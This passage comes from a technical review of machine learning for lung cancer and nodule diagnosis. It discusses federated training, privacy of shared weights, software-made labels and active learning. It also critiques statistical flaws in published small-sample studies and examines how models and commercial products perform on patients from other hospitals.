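Here *K* is the number of hospitals, *w*ₖ is the weight after training at hospital *k*, *n*ₖ is that hospital's number of cases and *n* is the total. Suppose a weight starts at 0.50. Training at hospital A, with 300 nodules, raises it to 0.54, and training at hospital B, with 100, lowers it to 0.42. The new value is 0.75 × 0.54 + 0.25 × 0.42 = 0.51. The German project counted all its hospitals equally, which here would lower the weight to 0.48 instead of raising it.

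If each hospital took one training step using all its cases, the weighted average of their networks would equal the result of one step on the pooled data. In practice, hospitals take many steps between averages to reduce communication. Their networks then become more different, especially when their patients or labels differ, and the averaged network may not work well at any of the hospitals.

This may have happened in the tuberculosis study. Chen and colleagues got an average AUC of 0.77 across the five cohorts with federated averaging, 0.80 with pooling and 0.81 with local training. Their own method reached 0.89. It added a second stage of federated training with a different averaging rule, then let each hospital fine-tune the shared network on its own patients. The improvement is large, but the comparison favours their method because the pooled network got no local fine-tuning. The team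 describes only training and test patients, with no separate validation group for choosing settings.

For other medical images, the performance of federated training more often falls between that of local and pooled training. *Federated learning with hyper-network* reports AUCs for classifying lung cancer tissue slides of 0.88–0.90 at single sites, 0.91 with federated averaging and 0.93 with pooling. The gaps were wider for dental X-rays in *Deep Learning-based Assessment of the Relation Between the Third Molar* (2026), with AUCs of 0.67 for local, 0.76 for federated and 0.83 for pooled training. Pooling also performed best in *Federated CT foundation models for multi-center detection of lymph node metastasis*, on pancreatic cancer, but the average of the pooled network's sensitivity and specificity was only 55% on patients in Berlin, compared with 50% for guessing.

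A review, *Advancing breast, lung and prostate cancer research with federated learning* (2024), found that federated training beat pooled training in 15 of 25 studies. This is surprising because a developer with pooled scans could run the federated procedure on them too. The result is more likely due to chance, local fine-tuning or a poorly tuned pooled network than to an advantage from keeping the scans apart.

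Bujotzek and colleagues tested federated training on working hospital computers rather than in a simulation. Their network outlined fluid around the lungs and two kinds of abnormal lung tissue, not nodules. Its Dice score (twice the overlap of two outlines divided by their total size) averaged 0.42 on hospitals left out of training. Combining its output with that of a network trained at the test hospital raised the average to 0.46. Federated training had the best average rank against single-hospital networks and combinations of their outputs. The researchers had no network trained on pooled data for comparison.

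Adding hospitals did not always improve the results. Three of the six hospitals had drawn outlines by hand. The other three had corrected outlines made by software, and these outlines contained more separate fragments. When a federation expanded from three hospitals to all six, neither group's results improved on every measure. The researchers could not inspect the other hospitals' scans, so they discovered some labelling problems only when the network performed poorly at a particular site.

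### What the shared weights can reveal

The German project's contracts classify shared networks as data that do not relate to patients. This settles a legal question between the partners but does not prove that nobody can recover patient information.

A very simple classifier shows why. It multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds a constant and converts the sum to a score. If it gives one cancer a score of 0.3, the slope of the error with respect to the constant is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7. The slope with respect to the diameter's weight is −0.7 times the diameter, or −5.6 for an 8 mm nodule. A server that receives both slopes can divide the second by the first to get the diameter, 8 mm, and can recover every other measurement in the same way.

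Scans are much harder to reconstruct from an update that combines hundreds of them. But a hospital with few cases combines fewer patients' scans in each update, and its network is more likely to memorise them. Someone who already has a person's scan may then be able to tell that the person was in the training set, because the network gives the scan an unusually confident score. Hospitals can encrypt their updates so that the server can access only the total, or add random noise to them. Noise gives stronger protection but tends to lower accuracy, especially when there are few cases.

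### Labels made by software

Researchers can also enlarge a training set by labeling more of the scans that already exist. The Imaging Data Commons is a public repository run by the US National Cancer Institute. Murugesan, McCrumb and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Annotations Dataset for Diverse Cancer Radiology Collections*, found that only 4% of the imaging studies in the collections they considered had outlines. They used neural networks to add outlines to 11 of the repository's collections.

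The researchers trained a network to find lung nodules on 883 LIDC-IDRI scans and ran it on more than 400 others. Two experts then corrected its output on 47 scans. The network had found only 26% of the nodules according to one expert's corrections and 37% according to the other's. The published scores imply that almost everything it marked was a nodule, but reviewers who start from a program's marks may tend to leave them in place. Its outlines of the whole lung were nearly perfect.

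One likely reason the network missed nodules is that the team trained it only on those that all four LIDC-IDRI radiologists had identified, so it learned to leave doubtful ones unmarked. If its output were used to train a second network, about two-thirds of the nodules would be labelled as normal lung. Random omissions would mainly lower all of the second network's scores, but if the missed nodules were mostly small or faint, it would learn to reject nodules of that kind.

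A radiologist reviewed only about a tenth of the scans, and a trained non-expert rated the rest. On combined PET and CT scans, their ratings of the same cases were not significantly correlated, so the non-expert's approval is weak evidence that a label is right.

Software labels worked better for the prostate. Murugesan and colleagues trained a network on 439 labelled MRI scans, used it to label 1,253 more, and trained a second network on all of them. On three other collections, the second network's outlines had average Dice scores of 0.88 to 0.91. Every scan has one prostate near the centre, so a simple rule could delete stray marks. No such rule exists for nodules, which can be anywhere and in any number. The team did not report the first network's scores on those collections, so the benefit of the extra labels is unknown.

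### Outcomes without marked nodules

Hospital records often show whether a patient had cancer but not which nodule was malignant. Trajanovski and colleagues trained a network on such weak labels in 2018. A detector picked out the ten largest nodules in each scan, the network scored them, and the highest score became the scan's score. If the nodules in a cancer patient's scan score 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, the scan gets 0.6, and training raises the score of the second nodule. If the first nodule was the cancer, training has raised the score of a benign one. Scans from patients without cancer help correct such mistakes, because their label applies to every nodule.

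The team tested the system without retraining on several other sets of scans with known diagnoses, and its AUC ranged from 0.86 to 0.94. One set came from a contest whose organizers had not disclosed their sources and might have included NLST patients, but Lahey's scans were independent.

This approach still needed marked nodules to train the detector, and the detector's errors affected the diagnosis. One version used a detector trained on LIDC-IDRI, which defines nodules as no larger than 30 mm. As a result, the detector missed some large tumours, and the system gave those patients a very low risk of cancer even though their disease was advanced.

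### Choosing which scans to label

Active learning uses a network's scores to select the images that would be most useful for an expert to label. The network scores unlabelled images, an expert labels those with the least certain scores, and the developer retrains the network and repeats the process. Suppose a detector proposes 10,000 spots and scores 9,000 of them below 0.05, 400 above 0.95 and 600 in between. Labelling only the 600 uncertain spots takes 6% of the work of labelling all 10,000.

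A network can give low scores to real nodules. If 2% of the 9,000 low-scoring spots are nodules, the expert never sees those 180, and they may include the unusual types that would be most useful for training. An expert who checked a random 300 of the low-scoring spots would find about six nodules, enough to show that the network is missing some. The test set should also be a random sample, because uncertain cases are harder than those in normal practice. To measure the benefit of labeling uncertain cases, a developer would compare the network with one trained on the same number of randomly chosen labels.

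Active learning suits positions and outlines, which a radiologist can supply on request, better than it suits outcomes.

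## Audits of published small-sample studies

In *Machine learning for medical imaging*, Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022) compiled 478 studies that used machine learning to diagnose Alzheimer's disease or its early stages, mostly from brain scans. Studies with more patients tended to report worse accuracy, although more training data should make a system better. This suggests that chance is not the only problem, because chance alone would make small studies report an accuracy that is too low about as often as one that is too high.

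Small studies may report better results than large ones because larger groups of patients tend to be more varied and closer to those a clinic sees, which makes them harder to classify. But selective publication would produce the same pattern even if every team worked correctly. Suppose a method's true AUC is 0.75, and only teams that measure a higher value publish their results. If their test sets are small enough to give a standard error of 0.08, the published AUCs will average 0.81. With larger test sets and a standard error of 0.02, they will average 0.77.

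Varoquaux and Cheplygina call the failure to publish disappointing results the "file drawer problem". They cite a survey of 410 popular computer science papers, in which 97% of the papers that used significance tests reported a significant finding. Researchers' hypotheses are very unlikely to be right that often, so many negative results probably went unpublished.

### How leakage raises a score

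Data leakage can inflate a single study's results, even if its authors publish everything. In *Generalizability of Machine Learning Models*, Maleki, Ovens and colleagues (2022) measured this effect by building each model twice, once with a deliberate error and once without. Their lung models had to tell apart two tissue patterns in 22,000 patches cut from 110 microscope slides of adenocarcinoma. They also used CT scans of 137 patients with head and neck cancer.

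| Error | Task | Apparent gain in F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Copying cases of the rarer class before the split | Recurrence of head and neck cancer | 71.2% |
| Augmenting images before the split | Tissue pattern in lung cancer | 46.0% |
| Putting patches from one patient on both sides of the split | Tissue pattern in lung cancer | 21.8% |
| Selecting features on all cases before the split | Three-year survival in head and neck cancer | 5.0% |

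Each lung figure compares just two trained networks, so its exact size is uncertain. The head and neck figures are averages over 100 repetitions. Feature selection had the smallest effect here, but its effect depends on how many features and cases a study has.

Augmenting images before separating the test set does so much damage because almost every test image can end up with another version of itself in the training set. Suppose a developer has one nodule image from each of 100 patients, makes four altered copies of each, and randomly assigns a fifth of the resulting 500 images to the test set. A test image has none of its four other versions in the training set only if all four also went to the test set. The chance of that is about 0.2⁴, or one in 625.

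Suppose a network matches half of the test images to patients in its training set and repeats the labels it learned for them, all of which are correct. On the other half, it is right 70% of the time, the same as for new patients. The measured accuracy is then 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 70% = 85%. With 100 test images, the 95% confidence interval runs from 78% to 92%, which excludes the true accuracy of 70%.

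To avoid the error, the developer would first set aside 20 patients and then augment the images of the other 80. The expected score would be about 70%, with an interval of roughly 50% to 90%. The correct procedure gives a result that looks worse and less precise, which makes it harder to publish.

Splitting by patient does not prevent every error. Maleki and colleagues also trained a network on X-rays of children with pneumonia and of healthy adults. The network had an F1 score of 98.7% on data of the same kind but recognised only 3.86% of healthy children as healthy, probably because it had learned to tell children from adults.

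### Choosing the best of many results

A team can also inflate its score by trying many models and reporting the one that did best on the test set. *Larger sample sizes are needed when developing a clinical prediction model* (Tsegaye, Snell and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 36 cancer studies from December 2022 that built prediction models with machine learning. The median study developed eight models, and one developed 64.

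If eight models are equally good, their errors are independent, and the standard error of each AUC is 0.05, the highest of the eight AUCs will be about 0.07 too high on average. Models tested on the same patients tend to make the same mistakes, and with a correlation of 0.8 the excess falls to about 0.03, which is still larger than many reported improvements. *Comparative performances of machine learning algorithms in radiomics and impacting factors* gives the same warning and suggests testing fewer algorithms on any one dataset.

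Researchers can still overfit when using cross-validation if they keep adjusting a method until its cross-validated score improves. Varoquaux and Cheplygina call this "overfitting by observer". They cite a demonstration in which such adjustments produced better-than-chance scores on random data.

Researchers also choose how to split patients between training and testing. An, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Radiomics machine learning study with a small sample size*, took measurements from brain tumour scans and randomly split the patients 1,000 times, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. They repeated the whole process on a random half of the patients.

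| Task | Patients | Average test AUC (standard deviation) | Average gap between cross-validated and test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glioblastoma or metastasis | 167 | 0.928 (0.038) | 0.039 |
| Glioblastoma or metastasis | about 83 | 0.879 (0.072) | 0.079 |
| Low- or high-grade meningioma | 258 | 0.799 (0.045) | 0.054 |
| Low- or high-grade meningioma | 129 | 0.697 (0.073) | 0.092 |

On the full set of 258 meningioma patients, one split gave an AUC of 0.882 in cross-validation and 0.667 on the test set. Another gave 0.709 in cross-validation and 0.911 on the test set. An and colleagues picked these splits as extreme cases, so the gap in a typical study would be smaller. But most studies use only one split, and their readers cannot tell whether it was lucky. A team that tried ten splits of the 129 patients and published the best would typically report an AUC of about 0.81 instead of 0.70.

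An and colleagues also tried repeated cross-validation, nested cross-validation and the bootstrap. The bootstrap corrected most of the optimism when the training and test patients differed moderately, but no method corrected it when the patients differed severely. Adding patients reduces the bias only gradually, and *Classification performance bias between training and test sets* reports that single splits still gave biased results with 700 mammography patients.

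### Claims that a new method is better

Most technical papers present a new method and compare it with older ones. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025), Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues checked these comparisons in 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a selective conference on medical image computing. The sample included 126 papers on classification and 221 on segmentation (outlining organs or lesions). More than 80% claimed that the new method was better, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested whether the difference was statistically significant.

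The auditors estimated the probability that each new method was no better than its closest rival. This probability exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers, and it exceeded 30% in 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers. Where it exceeded 5%, the published evidence was too weak to rule out chance by the usual standard, though that does not make the claims false.

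The median classification paper with a test set had 500 test images, and the typical gain in accuracy was 0.01, or five images. Suppose the two methods disagree on 45 of the 500 images, and the new one is right on 25 of those and the old one on 20. If the methods were equally accurate, the new one would still be right on at least 25 of the 45 about 28% of the time. With 4,000 images and the same proportions, the new method would be right on 200 of 360 disagreements, and a result at least that good would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. In simulations, Christodoulou and colleagues similarly found that confirming a gain of 0.01 takes at least eight times the median number of classification images.

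This calculation depends strongly on how often two methods are right on the same images, which papers rarely report. The auditors estimated it from other datasets, including a private one. Their conclusion held when they used higher and lower estimates, but the probability for any single paper is rough.

An earlier audit by much of the same team, *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024), looked only at the 221 segmentation papers. More than half gave no measure of variability, and only one gave confidence intervals. The team could reconstruct intervals for 77 papers. Their median width was 0.03, three times the median gap between the best method and the runner-up. The same omission also occurs in journals, not just at conferences. *How precise are performance estimates for typical medical image segmentation tasks?* (2022) found that only three of 51 papers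 on 3D segmentation in a leading journal gave a confidence interval or standard error for an independent test set.

A reported confidence interval can still be unreliable, because the usual ways of calculating one can fail with few cases. A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) checked whether intervals met this standard, using 19 models on each of 12 segmentation and 12 classification tasks. The number of cases needed for reliable intervals ranged from a few dozen to several thousand, depending on the performance measure and the method of calculation. Scores that give every class equal weight needed more cases than scores that pool all the cases. This matters for lung cancer, where malignant cases are usually the minority.

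A lung cancer contest shows how little separates the leading methods. In 2017 the website Kaggle offered $1 million in prizes for diagnosing lung cancer from CT scans. It supplied labelled scans from 1,397 patients, and 394 teams completed every phase, according to *Reproducible Machine Learning Methods for Lung Cancer Detection Using Computed Tomography Images*. Kaggle contests use a public test set, whose scores entrants see during the contest, and a private one that decides the winner. Varoquaux and Cheplygina compared the two scores for each algorithm in eight medical imaging contests. In five of them, including the lung cancer one, scores varied more between the two test sets than between the winner and an entry at the edge of the top 10%. The order of the leading lung cancer algorithms was therefore largely a matter of luck, though all of them may have been good.

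### Few studies justify their sample size

Researchers could avoid many of the problems of small samples by calculating how many patients they need before they start. In the review by Tsegaye and colleagues, only one of the 36 studies justified its sample size. Seventeen reported enough detail for the reviewers to calculate the minimum sample size for conventional regression. Five met it, and the median shortfall was 302 patients with the outcome. Machine learning usually needs more data than regression, so the real shortfall was probably larger. However, the review excluded studies that used only images, so it does not show how large the shortfall is for a typical lung CAD system.

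The reviewers give an example in which a team wants to predict who will develop lung cancer from 37 facts about each person, which requires estimating 49 quantities. If 5% of people develop the disease and the expected AUC is 0.68, the team needs at least 21,586 people, of whom 1,080 will have cancer. That is nearly as many cancers as all the located ones in the main public image collections. It is also 22 cancers per estimated quantity, compared with about five in the regression example in the first section. Weak predictors and a rare outcome both raise the requirement, so no fixed ratio works for every study.

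Imaging researchers have less guidance on sample size. Balki, Amirabadi and colleagues, in *Sample-Size Determination Methodologies for Machine Learning in Medical Imaging Research*, searched the literature up to 2018 and found 22 relevant articles among 167. Only four discussed how to determine a sample size, while the other 18 measured how performance changed with the number of cases. Some methods calculate the required number in advance from the properties of the algorithm. Others extrapolate a learning curve, so a team must already have collected some data.

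### A score of 99.25% on 133 images

Three recent lung papers show how these problems look to a reader who has only the published article. Chaddad, Peng and Wu (2025), in *Classification based deep learning models for lung cancer and disease*, report an accuracy of 99.25% on IQ-OTH/NCCD, a public set of 1,097 CT slices from 110 people. Forty had cancer, 15 had benign disease and 55 were normal. Their new network, ResNet50+, adds some components to the standard ResNet50 network.

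The test set had 133 images, so an accuracy of 99.25% means that ResNet50+ classified 132 correctly. The unmodified ResNet50 classified 128 correctly. Even if ResNet50+ corrected four of ResNet50's errors and made no new ones, the difference would not be statistically significant. If the two networks were equally accurate and disagreed on four images, the same network would be right on all four one time in eight by chance.

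Chaddad and colleagues report the number of patients in each class and the number of images in each part of the split. They followed good practice by using accuracy on a separate validation set to choose which version of the network to test. They do not state whether they kept each patient's slices in the same part of the split. They may have been unable to, because the public files do not link images to patients.

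The order of augmentation and splitting is also unclear. Augmentation raised the number of benign images from 120 to 359. The abstract describes this as enlarging the training set, but the methods section gives the enlarged total of 1,336 images for training, validation and testing combined. In every class, about 80% of the enlarged total is in the training set and 10% in each of the other sets, as would happen if the images were split after augmentation. But the test set has only 36 benign images, which could all be originals, so the counts do not prove that it contains altered copies.

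The article therefore neither shows that leakage occurred nor rules it out. Without knowing how the patients were divided, a reader cannot take 99.25% as the accuracy to expect on new people. Another group split the same collection by patient and got an accuracy of 81–83%, which is a safer guide.

Chaddad and colleagues also tested their network on COVIDx-CT, a much larger collection of scans showing COVID-19, other pneumonia or normal lungs. They do list separate patients for this dataset, with 4,249 for training, 560 for validation and 503 for testing. ResNet50+ was 78.45% accurate, slightly worse than the unmodified network's 80.58%, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. Because the task is different, the lower score can't show whether there was leakage in the lung cancer test, but it weakens the case that the added components help in general.

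### Patches from 247 chest X-rays

Aboelghiet, Shohieb and colleagues (2025), in *Automated lung cancer diagnosis from chest X-ray images using convolutional neural networks*, used JSRT, a Japanese collection of 247 chest X-rays. To get more training examples, they cut each X-ray into 11 overlapping patches, 2,717 in all, and discarded those that showed little lung. Their network was 83.19% accurate on patches in tenfold cross-validation.

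The researchers do not state whether all the patches from one X-ray stayed in the same fold. If not, the network could have trained on part of an area that it was later tested on. But the researchers also trained the same network on whole X-rays, where this cannot happen, and its accuracy was slightly higher, at 84.44%. This makes it less likely that the patch score was inflated. It also weakens the case for using patches with this network, although three standard networks gained three to six percentage points from them.

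The filter that removed irrelevant patches is also unlikely to have leaked diagnoses, because it compared the brightness of lung and non-lung areas within each patch and did not use the label. However, the team chose some settings based on their results, including the filter's cut-off and the number of patches. The number of patches had little effect, since accuracy with 8, 11 and 15 patches differed by less than one point. The effect of choosing the cut-off this way is unknown because the article gives no scores for the other cut-offs.

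With 247 images, the 95% interval around 84.44% runs from about 80% to 89%. The best earlier result that Aboelghiet and colleagues cite for the same collection, 82.43%, is well inside that range. They also label 154 of the X-rays as lung cancer, but these are the images that contain a nodule, and some of the nodules are benign. The network therefore learned to recognise X-rays with nodules, which is useful but easier to justify as nodule detection than as cancer diagnosis.

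### A rare cancer with ten test cases

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Deep Learning–Machine Learning Fusion of Clinical, Radiomic and Deep Learning Features*, tried to recognise mucinous adenocarcinoma, a rare lung cancer whose cells produce mucus. They studied 200 patients from one hospital in Tianjin, China, all with adenocarcinoma confirmed by a pathologist. Only 37 had the mucinous type. They randomly assigned 140 patients to training and 60 to testing, and used one image of each tumour, so slices from the same patient could not appear in both sets.

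Sun and colleagues used software to extract 3,883 features per tumour and a statistical method to reduce these to ten. They state that they selected features by cross-validation within the training group. The final model, which also used two signs that radiologists had noted on the scans, had an AUC of 0.982 in training and 0.878 on the test patients. They consider this drop typical and not a sign of severe overfitting. Some overfitting was almost certain with 27 mucinous cases in the training group and thousands of candidate features, but testing on separate patients largely prevents it from inflating the test AUC.

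That second figure is imprecise because the test group had only ten mucinous cancers. The published interval is 0.785 to 0.971, and Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a wider one, from about 0.73 to 1. The model's accuracy of 83.3% doesn't show that it can distinguish mucinous from non-mucinous tumours, because calling all 60 tumours non-mucinous would give the same accuracy.

The researchers also compared seven classifiers on the test patients before choosing a random forest. This may have raised the final AUC a little. But the random forest had the highest AUC in training too, so they might well have chosen it without looking at the test results. The final model was significantly better than one based on the radiologists' two signs alone (AUC 0.755) and one based only on features from a pre-trained neural network (0.678). It was not significantly better than a model based on radiomic features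 (0.771) or one that combined both kinds of computed feature (0.824).

### What a small study can still establish

Sun and colleagues defend their small sample by noting that mucinous tumours make up only 0.2–5% of lung adenocarcinomas, and that earlier imaging studies had 30 to 60 cases. Their 37 cases came from eight years of records. If those were all the eligible cases, the hospital would need more than 20 years to collect another 100. Requiring thousands of patients would end research on such diseases at single hospitals.

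This is a good reason to publish small studies, but it does not make their results more precise. Sun and colleagues can reasonably claim that CT images contain some information about this cancer type, since even the wider interval lies far above 0.5. They cannot show which of the seven classifiers is best, or how many patients a doctor would misclassify by relying on the model. According to *Classification performance bias between training and test sets*, such early work should show that an idea is feasible and justify the effort of a larger trial. A small study can also supply cases for that trial. Ten hospitals that each found four or five mucinous cancers a year would together have 100 in little more than two years.

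Maleki and colleagues list the reporting checklists TRIPOD, for prediction models, and CLAIM, for AI in medical imaging, along with PROBAST and QUADAS-2, which help reviewers judge the risk of bias. *AI and machine learning in medical imaging* (Samala, Drukker and colleagues, 2024) adds STARD, for studies of diagnostic accuracy, and best practices for CAD from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. Maleki and colleagues object that such guidelines mostly cover reporting and offer little advice on how to avoid the errors.

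Good reporting would still have answered most of the open questions about the three lung papers. Tsegaye and colleagues ask researchers to report the number of patients and outcome events at each stage, including before and after splitting the data and correcting any class imbalance. For the IQ-OTH/NCCD study, these counts would have shown whether augmentation came before or after splitting. Varoquaux and Cheplygina recommend separating the test data before any other step, documenting how the settings were chosen, and reporting confidence intervals. André and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration requires these intervals from companies seeking approval for AI devices. Academic papers therefore often meet a lower standard than commercial applications.

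Standards have risen since the early years of radiomics. The *Joint EANM/SNMMI guideline on radiomics in nuclear medicine* reports that papers from 2010 to 2015 often had fewer than 100 patients, sometimes fewer than 50, and did not test their findings on separate data. All three recent lung papers at least tested on images kept out of training.

Checklists don't address results that are never published. Varoquaux and Cheplygina suggest registered reports for this problem, in which a journal reviews the study plan and accepts the paper before anyone knows the results. They concede that this is awkward in machine learning, where researchers usually reuse existing data and could look at the results first. Registered reports would better suit studies of a rare lung cancer, because most of the patients needed for a larger study have not been scanned yet.

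## Tests on patients from other hospitals

In 2025, Li et al. tested eight lung cancer prediction models on nine groups of patients. No model performed best on every group, and most did much worse on some groups than on others.

The Mayo and Brock models are short formulas that combine facts such as age and smoking with a radiologist's description of the nodule. Sybil, the risk program mentioned earlier, and an older network by Liao et al. each read a single scan. Two more models compare scans taken at different times. The last two combine a scan with clinical facts, and one of these, DeepLungIPN, also uses a blood test. Li et al. retrained several of the networks on 5,436 NLST patients, 901 of them with cancer, and kept other NLST patients for testing. Data were missing for many combinations of model and patient group, so only Sybil and the Liao network could be run on all nine groups.

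The table shows Sybil's results. The ninth group is left out because it was nearly identical to the first.

| Patients | How doctors found the nodules | With cancer | Without | Mean slice thickness | Sybil's AUC | Recalculated 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLST | Screening | 149 | 749 | 2.1 mm | 0.881 | 0.84–0.92 |
| Vanderbilt | Screening | 24 | 858 | 0.8 mm | 0.779 | 0.67–0.89 |
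| Vanderbilt, three scans in five years | Screening or by chance | 37 | 182 | 0.8 mm | 0.763 | 0.67–0.86 |
| Vanderbilt and a veterans' hospital | By chance | 238 | 126 | 1.8 mm | 0.700 | 0.65–0.75 |
| Pittsburgh | By chance | 48 | 69 | 2.2 mm | 0.889 | 0.82–0.95 |
| DECAMP, 12 centres | By chance, matched for size | 64 | 67 | 1.7 mm | 0.606 | 0.51–0.70 |
| Colorado | By chance | 57 | 58 | 1.4 mm | 0.764 | 0.68–0.85 |
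| Vanderbilt | Nodules sent for biopsy | 230 | 143 | 0.9 mm | 0.623 | 0.57–0.68 |

The four models that Li et al. could test had AUCs between 0.497 and 0.623 on the biopsied nodules. A good program would be most useful in this group, because 143 of the 373 patients had a biopsy for a benign nodule.

### Which of the drops are real

The intervals in the table come from Hanley and McNeil's standard error formula, because those Li et al. printed are far too narrow. They report an AUC of 0.716 for the Mayo formula on the 115 Colorado patients, with an interval of 0.712 to 0.719. But each of the 57 cancers in that group contributes up to 0.018 to the AUC, so one unusual patient could move the result well outside that range. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of 0.048 and an interval of 0.62 to 0.81.

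The mistake seems to come from how Li et al. used the bootstrap. They drew 1,000 resamples of the patients, calculated the AUC in each, and reported the mean with a 95% interval. The spread of those 1,000 AUCs reflects the uncertainty from having few patients. The uncertainty of their mean is about 32 times smaller (the square root of 1,000), and it keeps shrinking with more resamples even though the number of patients stays the same. Dividing 0.048 by 32 gives 0.0015, which corresponds to an interval of about ±0.003, very close to the printed one.

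The paper's significance tests also treat resamples as new data. It reports that in Vanderbilt's screening programme, DeepLungScreening, a network that adds clinical information to the scan, was significantly better than Sybil, with an AUC of 0.810 against 0.779. That gap of 0.031 is smaller than the 0.042 that one of the 24 cancers can contribute to the AUC.

With realistic intervals, three of the drops in Sybil's AUC from its NLST result remain clear. The AUC was lower by 0.26 on the biopsied nodules (interval 0.19 to 0.33), by 0.28 on the DECAMP patients (0.17 to 0.38) and by 0.18 on the nodules found by chance at Vanderbilt and the veterans' hospital (0.12 to 0.25). The drops in Colorado and in the Vanderbilt patients with three scans are borderline, since both intervals start at about 0.02. There was no drop in Pittsburgh.

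The fall from 0.881 on NLST to 0.779 in Vanderbilt's screening programme is uncertain, because its interval, −0.01 to 0.22, includes zero. Li et al. use this fall as their example of a large gap between two sites with the same kind of patient. Of two other networks tested on both groups, the Liao network's AUC fell by only 0.03 and DeepLungScreening's rose by 0.03. The study is therefore good evidence that a screening model can fail on other kinds of patient, but weak evidence that it fails in another hospital's screening programme.

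### Screening trials in Europe

Larger tests suggest that models trained on American screening scans work well in European screening. Antonissen and colleagues tested their NLST-trained model on the first scans of 4,146 people in the Danish, Italian and Dutch-Belgian trials, which contained 180 malignant and 7,614 benign nodules. The AUC was 0.94 for cancers diagnosed at any point during screening. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a confidence interval of about 0.92 to 0.96.

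That result is less impressive next to the PanCan model (another name for the Brock formula), which scored 0.93 on the same nodules. The network had a clearer advantage on nodules of 5 to 15 mm, which often lead to an extra scan, scoring 0.90 against PanCan's 0.86. At a threshold low enough to catch every cancer diagnosed within a year, the network classed 68.1% of benign cases as low risk, compared with 47.4% for PanCan. A threshold chosen on the test patients would probably miss a few cancers elsewhere, but both models were compared in the same way.

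On the size-matched test described earlier, the network's AUC was only 0.79, and PanCan's fell to 0.60. The models and the cancers were the same, so the difference came from the choice of benign nodules.

A program's AUC is the share of all pairs of one cancer and one benign nodule in which it gives the cancer the higher score. Suppose that in 80% of the pairs in a screening trial, the cancer is much larger than the benign nodule, and a program ranks 98% of these pairs correctly. In the other 20%, the two are about the same size, and it ranks 79% correctly. Its overall AUC is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.79 = 0.94. Matching for size removes the easy pairs, which lowers the AUC to 0.79. PanCan's AUC falls further because its score depends heavily on diameter.

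*Enhancing Cancer Prediction in Challenging Screen-Detected Incident Lung Nodules* (2022) similarly argues that a test can inflate a model's apparent performance by mixing tiny nodules, which no doctor would act on, with obvious cancers. That mixture is still right for estimating how a model would perform across a whole screening programme. A size-matched test shows how much the model adds once the radiologist has measured the nodule. Scores of 0.94 and 0.79 in two papers may therefore come from equally good models.

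The winner of the LUNA25 contest did almost as well as Antonissen's model on size-matched European nodules, with an AUC of 0.78, although the contest's training set had 555 malignant nodules and Antonissen's had 1,249. The test sets and network designs differed, so the comparison is not controlled, but training on fewer than half as many malignant nodules evidently did not reduce performance much.

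Peeters and colleagues compared the program with radiologists on 300 of the test nodules, 100 of them malignant. The program's AUC (interval 0.73 to 0.84) was 0.08 higher than the radiologists' average of 0.70 (interval 0.65 to 0.74). At the same rate of false alarms, the program correctly classified 12% more of the malignant nodules. The organisers had picked the winner by its AUC on the full test set, which included these 300 nodules, so its score is probably slightly too high, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

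The radiologists may have done worse than they would in a clinic, where they could consult earlier scans and the patient's history. According to LUNA25's *Reader Study*, they received one scan, the patient's age and sex, and the nodule's volume and diameter. They scored each nodule from 0 to 100 and also graded its risk as low, intermediate or high. If the AUC of 0.70 comes from the 0 to 100 scores, the gap cannot be explained by the grades having only three levels.

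### Three marketed products on biopsied nodules

Herber, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence models for pulmonary nodule classification*, tested commercially available software from Contextflow, Infervision and Rayscape on 158 nodules from 152 patients at a German university hospital. Every nodule had a diagnosis from biopsy or surgery. Only 30 were benign; 67 were cancers that began in the lung, and 61 were metastases from other organs. The published results list the products by number instead of name.

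| Product | No risk category given | Benign | Intermediate | Malignant | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 30 | 35 | 76 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 44 | 20 | 48 | 46 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 91 | 1 | 61 | 5 | Not calculated |

The third product classified only six nodules as benign or malignant, too few to analyse. It gave no category for 91, some of which it had not detected, and its maker could not explain why the rest had none. For the other two products, the small number of benign nodules makes the AUCs imprecise. Even if both had scored all 158 nodules, the confidence intervals would run from about 0.53 to 0.73 and from 0.46 to 0.68. The second interval includes 0.5, so that product may have been no better than guessing.

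Between 44% and 89% of the nodules rated "intermediate" were malignant, depending on the product. The companies had set their thresholds for patients in whom cancer is much rarer, and Herber and colleagues did not adjust them for this hospital.

The results resemble those of Li et al. on biopsied nodules. Both studies included benign nodules only if a doctor had found them worrying enough to remove or sample. The German test was harder in another respect, because almost half of its malignant nodules were metastases, and the makers had trained the products mainly to recognise cancers that start in the lung.

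Herber and colleagues also looked for technical causes and report that one product did better on scans taken while patients held their breath (p = 0.03). But their table of 14 such tests has no row for breath-holding and lists that p-value beside the scanner's manufacturer. Fourteen independent tests of factors with no effect would produce at least one p-value this low about a third of the time. Blurring from breathing could plausibly mislead a network, but this study is weak evidence that it did.

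A different product did far better on routine patients. *Malignancy risk stratification for pulmonary nodules* describes a test of a cancer score that Optellum had trained on NLST scans. The test took place at a lung hospital in Heidelberg and excluded few patients, so that the group would resemble everyday practice. *Emerging technologies in thoracic surgery* gives AUCs of 0.92–0.93, apparently from the same test, across groups that included people with emphysema and scarring of the lungs. A model trained on screening scans can therefore work on other patients, at least when the test includes the nodules that doctors find easy to dismiss.

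Detection can suffer too. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* describes a test of two commercial detectors on 102 routine scans with slices 5 mm thick. The detectors found 80–89% of the 353 nodules and masses, with five to eight false alarms per scan, while radiologists found 90–94%, with two to four. Thick slices are a plausible cause because they blur small nodules, but confirming this would require running the same detectors on thin slices of the same patients.

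### What companies disclose

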